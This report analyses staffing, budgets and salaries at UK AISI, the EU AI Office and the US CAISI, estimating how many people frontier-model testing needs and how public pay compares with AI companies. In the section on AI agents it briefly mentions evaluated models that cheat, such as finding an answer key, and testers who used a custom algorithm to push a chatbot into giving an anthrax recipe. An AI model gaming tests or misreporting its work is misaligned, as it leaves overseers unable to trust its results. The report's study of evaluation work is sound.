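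Good figures for CAISI are scarcer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI therefore had at most about 83 people if that comparison used the British total of 250, or about 33 if it used the newspaper's 100. CAISI's $10 million budget makes the smaller number more plausible, because with 83 people it would have only about $120,000 per person for salaries, computing and everything else. But another agency could be paying some of its staff.

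ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Transformer, however, wrote that many people consider the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and identified Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

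### Budgets

UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year. Mint reported that the government granted it £240 million in 2025, enough for just over three and a half years at that rate. The £360 million in the New York Times report seems to be the government's total backing for the institute, so it should not be compared with other organisations' yearly budgets.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used, nearly nine times as much. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV in November gave a similar ratio, putting CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's figure of "almost six times" looks too low.

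Both governments have discussed spending more. A bill before the US House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee and then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the work would require.

In Britain, the October 2026 Budget included another £120 million for UK AISI. Neither The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* nor techUK's *Budget Bytes* gave the period the money covers. It would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would add £30 million a year, or about 45 percent, if spread over four. If the institute kept spending about £264,000 per employee, its average with 250 staff and a £66 million budget, the extra £30 million a year would support roughly 110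 more people, about 40 of them technical.

The same Budget may make those people harder to find. techUK lists £165 million for a national AI biosecurity initiative, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents caused by rogue AI agents. The initiative and the unit will probably compete with UK AISI for specialists.

A current yearly budget for the AI Office is harder to establish. Transformer's 2025 article cited a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The article compared this with UK AISI's initial £100 million, so the figure may describe start-up funding. The office is also part of a large Commission department, which may pay for some of its staff and services. Dividing €46.5 million by the number of employees would therefore not reliably estimate the office's spending per employee.

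Differences in access to computing make the comparison harder still. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, on top of its yearly budget. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Office's strategy for obtaining computing power remains unclear, and warn that relying on commercial cloud providers could create security problems when tests use sensitive data.

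The table compares the main figures. For scale, it also includes METR and the authority Germany planned for enforcing the AI Act.

| Body | Date | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | December 2024 | About 85 | Not given; about 30 people worked on the AI Act | Not given | Voss |
| AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | Not given; 38 people in the safety unit | €46.5m in a 2025 report, period unclear | Soares; Transformer |
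| UK AISI | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 | Not given | Transformer |
| UK AISI | About early 2026 | Not given | More than 100 | £66m a year | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Not given | $10m a year | Transformer; FedScoop |
| METR | 2026 | 30 | Not given | Not given | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| German authority | September 2025 draft law | 100 full-time posts planned | Not given | Not given | Gardhouse and colleagues |

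### Proposals for a larger AI Office

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, made one of the first specific demands for staff. He wanted the regulation and safety units to have more than 200 people between them by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 they had 72.

Voss took the number from the Commission's Digital Services Act enforcement team, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 people. Voss wanted the same ambition for AI. Virkkunen's *Answer for question E-001868/25* (2025) later gave the exact aim as 202 full-time posts. Voss argued that most of the new AI staff should work on the most advanced models, because the office needs expertise in every systemic risk, the market and the law, and has to keep pace with the technology.

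The comparison shows what the Commission can do when it prioritizes enforcement. But supervising online platforms is different work, and Voss did not estimate how many models or documents his 200 people would handle. His claim that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight exaggerates the gap, because he compared UK AISI's entire staff, then more than 150, with only the 30 or so people in the AI Office who worked on the Act.

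Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models made a similar request, for 100 full-time posts in the safety unit and 200 for all AI Act work. Their numbers carry some weight because these experts knew in detail what companies would submit under the code, and so what the office would have to read. The safety unit has a little over a third of the staff they proposed.

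Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has proposed at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Its reasoning, as Christoph summarises it, is that the staff and budget projected for the office look inadequate for the enforcement it will have to do. According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the number in an open letter to the Commission. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, says the work will probably require more than 150. These figures are so close that they may all come from the same estimate, so they should not count as three separate findings.

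The target of growing from 36 to 160 people by the end of 2030 is ambitious but not unreasonable. It would mean adding about 31 people a year for four years. That is fewer than the Commission has proposed for 2027 alone, although the 2027 posts are for two units and include support staff.

Gardhouse and colleagues instead compare the AI Office with METR, which employs 30 people and focuses on the risks of AI agents. The office must cover those risks and many others with a safety unit not much larger. The comparison shows how broad the office's task is, but it is a weaker guide to how many staff the office needs, because METR also does research and the office can ask developers for their own test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another policy organisation, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited resources on the few developers with the most capable models. It could then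 manage with fewer testers than a body that tried to examine everything.

Testing is only part of the work. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal information requests, which the office sent on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Lawyers can handle most of the copyright replies, but the safety replies need people who can recognise a weak evaluation. The office now also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own models, as well as AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

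### A rough estimate of the testing work

None of these proposals starts from the time that testing takes. A simple calculation can:

staff = (models per year × risk areas × person-weeks per test) ÷ working weeks per person

Testing 20 models a year in 4 risk areas would require 80 tests, each covering one model in one risk area. If each test takes 12 person-weeks (a person-week is one week of one person's work), the total is 960 person-weeks a year. That would occupy 24 people full-time, assuming each works 40 weeks a year.

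These inputs are illustrative but not arbitrary. Five developers each releasing four significant models or updates a year would produce 20 releases. The Commission has singled out four serious threats: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Twelve person-weeks is three people working for four weeks, which is plausible for a test with manual work and some expert red-teaming under UK AISI's 2024 scheme. Forty working weeks a year allows for holidays, illness and training.

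Changing one or two inputs at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Case | Models per year | Risk areas | Person-weeks per test | Weeks per person spent on tests | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| Only the ten most capable models | 10 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Lighter tests | 20 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| Deeper tests | 20 | 4 | 24 | 40 | 48 |
| Half of working time goes to research and tools | 20 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
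| More models and more risks | 30 | 6 | 12 | 40 | 54 |
| Deeper tests, half of working time for research and tools | 20 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 96 |

The number of person-weeks per test is the hardest input to estimate, because bodies publish their results without saying how much labour they took. It also varies from model to model. A sensible team would test most models lightly and save its experts for the worrying ones. If 60 of the 80 tests took 3 person-weeks each and the other 20 took 24 each, the total would fall to 660 person-weeks, or about 17 people, even though the most important tests would get twice the time.

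The starting figure of 24 leaves out the people needed to design new tests, maintain the software, secure the machines and study problems such as sandbagging. UK AISI also researches how to make models safer and how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. So its technical staff of more than 100, which is close to the figure in the last row of the table, is not obviously too large for its role.

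The calculation also ignores specialisms. Twenty-four people across four risk areas is only six per area. For small workloads, the result can be too low to be practical. Testing five models in two areas comes to three people, but a body with three testers would have no expert in one field whenever one of them went on leave. Two threat specialists in each of four areas make eight people, not counting the engineers and machine-learning researchers who work with them.

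The AI Office can choose how many of the 20 models to test, because the AI Act allows evaluations on certain grounds but does not require them. Testing five a year in all four areas would take six full-time people by this formula, or perhaps a dozen with reasonable cover. The safety unit could probably supply them, but it would struggle to test every major model while also meeting its legal duties.

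On these numbers, testing alone does not justify 160 or 200 people. The case for that many has to depend on the office's other duties, including investigations, document reviews and the supervision of AI systems built on the models.

### Why an average is not enough

In this example, a team of 24 can do a year's work only if the models arrive at even intervals, which they don't. In September and October 2026, testers had to split their time over about six weeks among three developers' models, Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

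With nobody on leave, 24 people can supply 96 person-weeks in four weeks. Testing one model in all four areas takes 48 person-weeks, so they can finish testing two models in that time. Testing three would need 36 people, and testing four would need 48 people. If the team's purpose is to give advice before release, it cannot make up the shortfall in a quiet month.

Releases would bunch together even if developers chose their dates at random. Twenty models a year average about 1.5 in each four-week period. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate, three or more would arrive in about 20 percent of those periods, or two or three times a year. Real releases may cluster more than this, because companies watch one another and may time their launches to compete. Pre-release access can also be much shorter than four weeks, and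 extra staff help less when time is that short, because some of the work has to be done in sequence.

A public body can prepare for this by employing more people than the average requires and letting them do research between releases. A team of 36 would spend two-thirds of its time on tests in an ordinary year and could still test three models at once. UK AISI's mix of testing and research suits this arrangement well, although research suffers if managers interrupt it for every launch. A public body can also test some models less thoroughly, or agree dates with developers in advance, which works only if the developers keep to those dates.

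The AI Office has more control over its timing because it can evaluate a model already on the market and set deadlines for information. A busy month therefore need not prevent an evaluation. But delay is risky when the suspected danger is serious, because people are using the model while the office waits for staff.

### How far AI agents reduce the work

Staffing estimates from a year or two ago may be too high if AI agents can now do much of the testing. Some testing is already automated. The New York Times described how four experts at UK AISI tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe. Four people could not have typed that many attempts, but they still had to choose the target, write the algorithm and recognise a dangerous answer.

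Agents can probably do more than this. Setting up a target machine or repairing a scaffold often takes about as long as the 14-hour cyber tasks that the best models usually complete with a large computing budget, and it requires some of the same skills. UK AISI's staff probably work with agents already, since its Model Transparency team wants applicants who can supervise agents.

There is less evidence on how much time this saves. Anthropic has reported shifting a growing share of its development work to its own AI, according to an article by Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That makes large savings in testing plausible, but it is a company's account of building models. Evaluators have to meet a different standard because, although a developer can often see whether new code makes a product better, a faulty test may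 produce a believable score.

Suppose that 7 of the 12 person-weeks in the earlier calculation go to building the environment, running the model and making a first pass through the transcripts. The other 5 go to choosing the threat, designing the tasks, judging difficult cases and writing up the result. If agents halved the staff time spent on the first group of tasks, each test would take 8.5 person-weeks and the team would need 17 people instead of 24. If they cut that time by 80 percent, the team would need about 13. Even if those tasks took no staff time at all, the rest would still be a full year's work for 10 people.

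Checking an agent's work would use up some of the gain. An agent that cheats as readily as the models in UK AISI's and METR's evaluations might build a test that is easy to pass, or mark a run as valid when the tested model had found the answer key. If checking took one extra person-week per test, the team in the example would need two more people.

A model used to help test another may share its blind spots if both come from the same developer, and so miss the behaviour that the testers are looking for. A model from a rival company reduces that risk, but government testers may be reluctant to send it sensitive information about hostile groups. They could instead run an open model on their own machines, though it may be less capable.

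People are hardest to replace in work that depends on judgement, such as choosing which threat to test for or interpreting an ambiguous transcript, and in work where someone must take responsibility for the result. A company facing a fine or a recall may bring a legal challenge against an AI Office finding, and an official cannot defend the finding by saying that an AI agent produced it.

The amount of testing is growing too. Now that a model can finish UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, testers will soon need a harder test. Agents may also help developers release models more often. If the number of models in the example rose from 20 to 30 a year while agents cut each test to 8.5 person-weeks, the team would need 25 or 26 people, slightly more than it needed for 20 models without agents.

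## The pay gap with AI companies and the means of narrowing it

Even if AI agents take over much of the routine testing, a public body must still persuade people with scarce skills to turn down better-paid work. UK AISI, the AI Office and CAISI each follow different salary rules. All three pay much less than AI companies do, though part of the gap comes from choices that governments could change.

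### How UK AISI builds a salary

The UK's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. The institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells candidates that the allowance arrives in the same paycheck and that they can spend it as they like. The split matters mainly for pensions, because the institute contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance.

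The current scale comes from the AI Security Institute's red team advertisement, which had a September 2026 deadline. The 2025 base salaries come from the institute's earlier advertisement for a research lead. The last column applies the 28.97 percent rate to the 2026 base.

| Level | Total salary, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 | Employer pension contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
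| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

At Level 7, the allowance makes up almost half of the salary. If the institute paid pension contributions on the full £145,000, they would come to about £42,000 a year instead of £21,613. The pension is still generous by private-sector standards, but it is worth less than a candidate would guess from the headline salary and the contribution rate.

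Base salaries rose by between 8 and 12 percent from one advertisement to the next, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amount, so total pay did not change. Staff gained only through their pensions, by about £1,700 a year at the top of the pay scale if the contribution rate was the same in 2025. If prices rose 3 percent over the year, a salary of £145,000 lost about £4,200 in purchasing power.

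The AI Security Institute also offered these pay levels for its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, who plans and runs research programmes but need not be a machine-learning researcher. It places both jobs outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data work because, it says, they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

### What the AI Office can offer

The AI Office plans to fill its roughly 40 posts for 2027 with contract agents, who are EU employees on fixed-term contracts. Technology specialists would join in Function Group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract agents. Their first contract lasts one year, and the European Commission can extend it to a total of six years.

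EU law sets the pay for each grade. The monthly amounts below are from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025), and the yearly amounts are twelve times the monthly ones.

| Grade in Function Group IV | Monthly basic salary, lowest to highest step | Yearly basic salary |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | €4,449–€5,034 | €53,400–€60,400 |
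| 14 | €5,034–€5,696 | €60,400–€68,400 |
| 15 | €5,696–€6,445 | €68,400–€77,300 |
| 16 | €6,445–€7,292 | €77,300–€87,500 |
| 17 | €7,292–€8,250 | €87,500–€99,000 |
| 18 | €8,250–€9,335 | €99,000–€112,000 |

These rates took effect in July 2025 and will soon be slightly out of date. Union Syndicale (2026), a trade union for EU staff, told its members to expect no interim rise for the first half of 2026 but a normal annual adjustment at the end of the year, with back pay.

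A new recruit is unlikely to reach the top grades in the table. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) places recruits with less than 5 years of experience at grade 13, those with 5 to 17 years at grade 14, and those with 17 or more at grade 16. If the AI Office grades people similarly, a specialist with 20 years of experience would start on about €77,300, and a six-year limit leaves little time to reach grade 18.

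Allowances add a good deal to basic pay. Staff who move to Brussels from another country can receive an expatriation allowance of 16 percent of basic salary, according to Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a guide from the EU body for fusion research. Staff with families can also claim a household allowance of €241 a month plus 2 percent of basic salary, €527 a month for each dependent child, and help with education costs. The guide's examples for other cities, with local cost-of-living adjustments removed, imply that an expatriate at grade 13 in Brussels takes home about €4,220 a month without children and €5,310 with one child. UK AISI has no such supplement, so the Brussels offer looks better to a parent than to a single person.

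EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. Instead, they pay a progressive EU tax of up to 45 percent and a solidarity levy of up to 7 percent, according to *Πότε παίρνουν αυξήσεις η Ούρσουλα και οι Επίτροποι;*, an article in the Cypriot outlet Philenews that relays Euronews reporting. The top rates apply only to high salaries. At grades 13 and 14, the EU tax takes well under a tenth of basic pay, less than the 13.1 percent that goes to pension contributions.

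In 2025, András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left the office little room to attract people from companies. The Commission has little room within a grade, but it has some choice over which kind of post it creates. In September 2026 the EU's recruitment office opened a competition for permanent officials at grade AD 8, with artificial intelligence as one of two fields. Pay at AD 8 starts at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year, which is 77 percent more than the bottom of grade 14. The expatriation allowance raises this to about €124,000, roughly what UK AISI pays in the middle of Level 5.

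insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*, a Greek article, described the competition as the hiring of 240 AI specialists and 254 in cybersecurity. But EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* makes clear that successful candidates go onto reserve lists, from which EU institutions may later recruit. The AI Office would have to find permanent posts for them and compete with other departments. Candidates can submit supporting documents until January 2027, so the lists will not help it soon.

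### The federal ceiling on CAISI's pay

CAISI hires under US federal pay law, which limits ordinary salaries to $197,200 in 2026. Its parent agency, NIST, groups staff into broad pay bands instead of the standard federal grades, but the same limit applies. Agencies can get approval for special rates in occupations where they struggle to recruit. Those rates raise lower and middle salaries but cannot exceed the same limit.

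For a post that needs exceptional expertise, an agency can seek "critical pay" authority, which normally allows a salary above the ordinary ceiling, up to $253,100. It can also offer a recruitment bonus of up to 25 percent of a year's salary for each year of agreed service, for a maximum of four years. But a federal employee's total pay for a year is generally also limited to $253,100, so someone near the ordinary salary ceiling could collect only about $56,000 of the bonus in any one year.

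### What AI companies and METR pay

In spring 2026, OpenAI advertised a job much like some at UK AISI. The hire would protect models against data poisoning, build tools to interpret their reasoning and track how far AI was automating the company's own research. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* gave the pay range as $295,000 to $445,000. Such advertised ranges usually leave out equity, the shares or share options that AI companies give staff on top of salary.

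Non-profit evaluators now pay similar amounts in cash. METR offers up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Business Insider interview. That is more than the top of OpenAI's range, although METR offers no shares and its highest salary may not be typical. A tester who wants independence from the companies can therefore earn far more at METR than at any of the three public bodies.

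The table puts the posted ranges side by side, at $1.33 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro.

| Employer | Posts | Yearly pay before tax | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Contract agents, Function Group IV, before allowances | €53,400–€112,000 | $63,000–$132,000 |
| UK AISI | Technical staff, including the allowance | £65,000–£145,000 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| CAISI | Most federal posts | Up to $197,200 | Up to $197,200 |
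| OpenAI | Safety researcher, before any equity | $295,000–$445,000 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| METR | Highest advertised salary | Up to $503,000 | Up to $503,000 |

The bottom of OpenAI's range is about $100,000 above the ordinary ceilings at UK AISI and CAISI, and equity can make total packages much larger. Transformer reported that technical workers at the top companies can "easily" earn seven figures, and that some packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest packages go to a very small number of star researchers, and a government hiring someone to build cyber tests does not have to compete with them.

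### One engineer in three cities

Take a research engineer with eight years of experience, single and without children, who has an offer in London, Brussels and San Francisco. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- In London, UK AISI pays £110,000, the middle of Level 5. The engineer pays income tax and National Insurance at 2026–27 rates and puts 7.35 percent of base salary into the civil service pension.
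- In Brussels, the AI Office pays the lowest step of grade 14 plus the expatriation allowance. EU tax and compulsory contributions take about 21.5 percent of basic salary, slightly more than in Fusion for Energy's example for grade 13. The allowance is free of tax.
- In San Francisco, OpenAI pays $370,000, the middle of its range. The engineer pays federal and California taxes at roughly 2026 rates, takes the standard deductions and saves nothing extra for a pension.
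- The company's equity is worth half the salary each year, and the engineer pays tax on it as ordinary income. This is an illustrative figure, since OpenAI's equity offer for the post is not public.

| | London, UK AISI | Brussels, AI Office | San Francisco, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | £110,000 ($146,000) | €70,100 ($83,000) | $370,000 |
| Net pay | £70,500 ($94,000) | €57,000 ($67,000) | $224,000 |
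| Equity each year, before tax | None | None | $185,000 |
| Gross pay with equity | $146,000 | $83,000 | $555,000 |
| Net pay with equity | $94,000 | $67,000 | $317,000 |

The Brussels offer is 43 percent below the London one before tax, but only 28 percent below it after tax because the Brussels salary is lightly taxed. Tax narrows the gap with San Francisco much less. Excluding equity, the company engineer takes home 2.4 times as much as the one at UK AISI and 3.3 times as much as the one in Brussels. With equity, the multiples rise to 3.4 and 4.7.

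Living costs are also higher in San Francisco. If everything there cost 50 percent more than in London, the company's net salary would buy what about $149,000 buys in London, still almost 60 percent more than UK AISI's offer. The public employers' pension contributions, which the table leaves out, close a little more of the gap. UK AISI would contribute almost £18,000 a year for this engineer.

The equity figure is the least certain. On the same salary, a seven-figure package would need equity worth $630,000 a year. Equity can also lose its value, and staff may have to wait years to sell it. IBTimes UK reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make its equity easier to sell. An engineer who leaves OpenAI early would usually also give up unvested shares, so joining a government would cost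 that person more than the table shows.

Many candidates in London will never consider moving to California, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have London offices. If one of them paid an engineer only 60 percent of the San Francisco salary, that would be about £167,000 before equity, about 50 percent more than at UK AISI.

### Whether pay decides the matter

Some people do accept the pay cut. Transformer gives the examples of Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google on an even lower pay scale. But a list of people who joined cannot show how many refused. None of the three bodies publishes the records needed to show this, which would cover every offer made, what the candidate was earning at the time and why any who refused did so.

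In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received. Offers that let them publish and follow their own scientific interests paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. As a rough guide, if AI engineers would also give up a quarter of their pay, a job paying about $278,000 with that freedom would appeal to them as much as one paying $370,000 without it. UK AISI's Level 5 salary is a little over half of $278,000, so that freedom could explain only part of the pay cut its recruits accept.

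Besides publication, the institute promises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and research without pressure to ship a product. These things probably matter to good candidates. In Israel, where companies offer AI researchers up to NIS 90,000 a month plus stock options, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* reported that researchers often choose an employer based on the problems, the colleagues and the computing resources.

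But AI companies are also strong on most of those points. Anthropic's staff see Anthropic's models earlier than any outside tester. UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the companies and on Washington, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. If the institute missed several more models, both its tests and its recruitment would suffer. A government has a clearer advantage in work that no single developer can offer, such as comparing rival companies' models or advising ministers directly. The AI Office also has legal powers over the companies, which may appeal to people who doubt that voluntary testing changes much.

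The EU's wider recruitment supports the view that the problem is specific to AI skills. About 170,000 people applied for 1,500 entry-level posts in the EU institutions in 2026, according to *«المفوضية الأوروبية».. جهة مرموقة بحوافز مالية وضغوط عمل خاصة* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

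METR's founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, said, however, that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of people. It has only 35 staff and would like to be many times larger. If an employer that pays up to $503,000 cannot find enough evaluators, a government that raised its salaries to that level might mostly hire people away from METR, leaving the total number of evaluators outside AI companies about the same.

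This limits what higher pay can do in the short term, but the present salaries are still a problem. Most people with the relevant experience work at companies, and higher public pay would draw at least some of them into government. METR also pays less than the largest company packages once equity is counted. METR's difficulty in hiring is therefore weak evidence that higher pay would not help, though it is good evidence that money alone will not produce experienced testers quickly.

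The comparison between UK AISI and the AI Office is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The institute pays more and grew faster, and at least two people moved from the office to the institute in 2025. But the institute also recruits from more countries and hires more quickly, so pay may account for only part of its success.

### Who does not apply

A government body that pays well below the market gets applications only from people who want to work there and can afford to. Even if it has strong applicants and fills its posts, it may still lack the people it most needs, because they may never have applied.

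The pay gap probably makes senior people harder to hire and keep than junior ones. UK AISI's top salary is about twice its lowest, while company pay keeps rising with seniority, and equity widens the difference. A recent graduate gives up less and may see two years at the institute as good training for a company job. An engineer in her forties with a mortgage, children and a large block of unvested shares gives up far more. If so, public bodies will find it easier to hire people who run tests than people who have led the training of a frontier model.

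Low pay may also narrow the range of opinion among evaluators. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have a stronger reason to take a pay cut than people who think the risk is small. A team made up mostly of the first group could still do excellent work, but it might test too little for mundane harms, and companies could more easily dismiss its warnings. Former company staff who have already sold shares can afford the cut and bring the right experience, but any shares they have kept could create a conflict of interest.

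An experiment in Mexico weakens the argument that low pay helps by keeping out people who care mainly about money. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government programme that advertised the same public jobs at a higher salary in some randomly chosen places than in others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, and they were no less motivated to serve the public. The jobs were in community development in poor towns, which is very different from testing frontier models, and the salaries were far lower. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that higher pay would fill a public institute with people who do not believe in its work.

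### Separate pay scales

The United States has faced this problem before, in finance. A 1989 law let the main federal bank regulators set pay outside the ordinary federal scale and directed them to keep it comparable across their agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock markets, stayed on the ordinary scale for another 13 years.

The SEC was losing many of its staff before Congress let it set higher pay in 2002. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 1,000 SEC employees, about a third of the staff, had left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000 the SEC lost about 15 percent of its attorneys, accountants and examiners, more than twice the rate for comparable federal jobs.

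The audit is good evidence that an agency suffers when its pay falls far behind that of private firms and other regulators, but weaker evidence that higher pay cures the problem. The technology boom that had pushed up private salaries in the late 1990s collapsed before the SEC's new pay scale took effect, so some of the pressure on the agency would have eased anyway. The regulators have never matched what banks and law firms pay their most senior people, but have tried to offer enough that a good examiner could stay without a large sacrifice. That is a more realistic aim for AI testers than matching OpenAI's pay.

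Congress could give CAISI the same freedom, but CAISI would also need more money. At the lower estimate of about 33 staff, paying each of them $250,000 would cost $8.25 million a year, leaving less than $2 million of its $10 million budget for pensions, computing and everything else. CAISI would still be a small employer if the bill to double its budget passed.

UK AISI's technical allowance already works much like a separate pay scale. Ministers could raise it without changing base salaries for the rest of the civil service. The AI Office has the hardest task, because the EU's staff rules apply to all EU institutions. The member states and the European Parliament would have to agree on a new scale. Creating more permanent posts at AD 8 or above would not require a new pay table, but it would require money and political support.

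The usual objection to paying technical staff an allowance is that it is unfair. At UK AISI, a technical employee at Level 5 can earn £115,000, including an allowance on top of a base salary of £61,620. A policy adviser on the same base salary without the allowance would earn a little over half as much, perhaps while working on the same report. UK AISI's technical staff also earn more than some researchers outside government. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for senior research associates at £57,000 to £58,482, less than UK AISI's lowest technical salary. A higher allowance could help the government test models by drawing people away from other publicly funded research.

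Governments can partly justify paying evaluation experts more than policy advisers. They already pay more for some scarce skills, and equal pay would be little comfort to a policy adviser if none of their colleagues could check a company's claims. The case for an allowance is strongest when it responds to a real shortage and the employer reviews it regularly. It is weaker for jobs that other civil servants could do. UK AISI's decision to offer the full scale to programme managers may well be justified, since they need to understand the research, but colleagues will want evidence that lower pay had failed to attract or keep suitable people.

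### Charging the companies

Some regulators make the companies they supervise pay for the work. British financial regulators run on fees from the firms they oversee. Similarly, Article 43 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay the European Commission a yearly fee towards its supervision costs. Each company's share depends on its number of EU users, and no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year. The first year's fees came to about €45 million.

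The AI Act has no general fee of this kind for developers of frontier models. Copying the platform rules exactly would fail because they cap the fee based on net income, so a company that makes no profit would pay nothing. That would exempt OpenAI, one of the companies that most needs supervision. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and did not expect a profit before 2030.

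A cap based on revenue would avoid this. In March 2026, OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. At 0.05 percent, it would pay up to $12 million (about €10 million), which would hardly affect its finances. That is more than twice the basic salaries of 38 specialists at the start of AD 8, and the AI safety unit had 38 people in July 2026.

The EU would have to write the rules carefully. In September 2025 its General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set out how it counted users. The judges did not object to the fee itself, and they left the decisions in effect for up to a year to let the Commission correct the mistake.

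A regulator that relies on companies' fees for its income may treat those companies gently. One warning comes from American banking, where the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and lenders could sometimes choose it over another regulator. Countrywide, then one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved to its supervision in 2007. Several of the biggest institutions under the office's supervision failed in the financial crisis that followed, and Congress abolished the office.

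The danger there came mostly from the lenders' freedom to choose their supervisor. A developer that wants to sell a model in the EU cannot avoid the AI Office by picking a different supervisor, and it could not withhold a fee that the law fixed by formula. The Commission could make the office even less dependent on the developers it supervises by collecting the money centrally and setting the office's budget separately. The worry is more serious for UK AISI and CAISI because both rely on voluntary cooperation. A charge for testing would give developers another reason to decline, and a developer that paid willingly would look more like a client than a supervised company.

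A fee also would not raise anyone's salary by itself. If the AI Office collected €10 million, it would still have to pay its contract agents on the EU salary table. The money could fund more posts, or permanent posts at higher grades, but only a decision about grades would make each job more attractive.

### What higher pay would cost

Matching company salaries would be expensive for a testing body, though the sum would be small for a government. Suppose UK AISI has 100 technical staff who earn £110,000 on average. Raising their pay to the middle of OpenAI's range, about £278,000, would cost roughly £19 million a year, including the employer's 15 percent National Insurance contribution. That is 29 percent of the institute's £66 million annual budget, and the staff would still have no equity. A smaller rise of £50,000 each would cost just under £6 million a year, or about 9 percent of the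 budget.

The larger rise might be poor value. Companies have far more money and could respond by raising their own offers. The rise would also use £19 million of the extra £30 million a year that the October 2026 Budget may provide, enough to pay for about 70 more people at the institute's present average cost. The institute could instead keep most salaries as they are and add a level or two above £145,000 for a few people with experience it cannot otherwise get. Ten such posts at £250,000 would cost about £1.2 million more than ten at Level 7.

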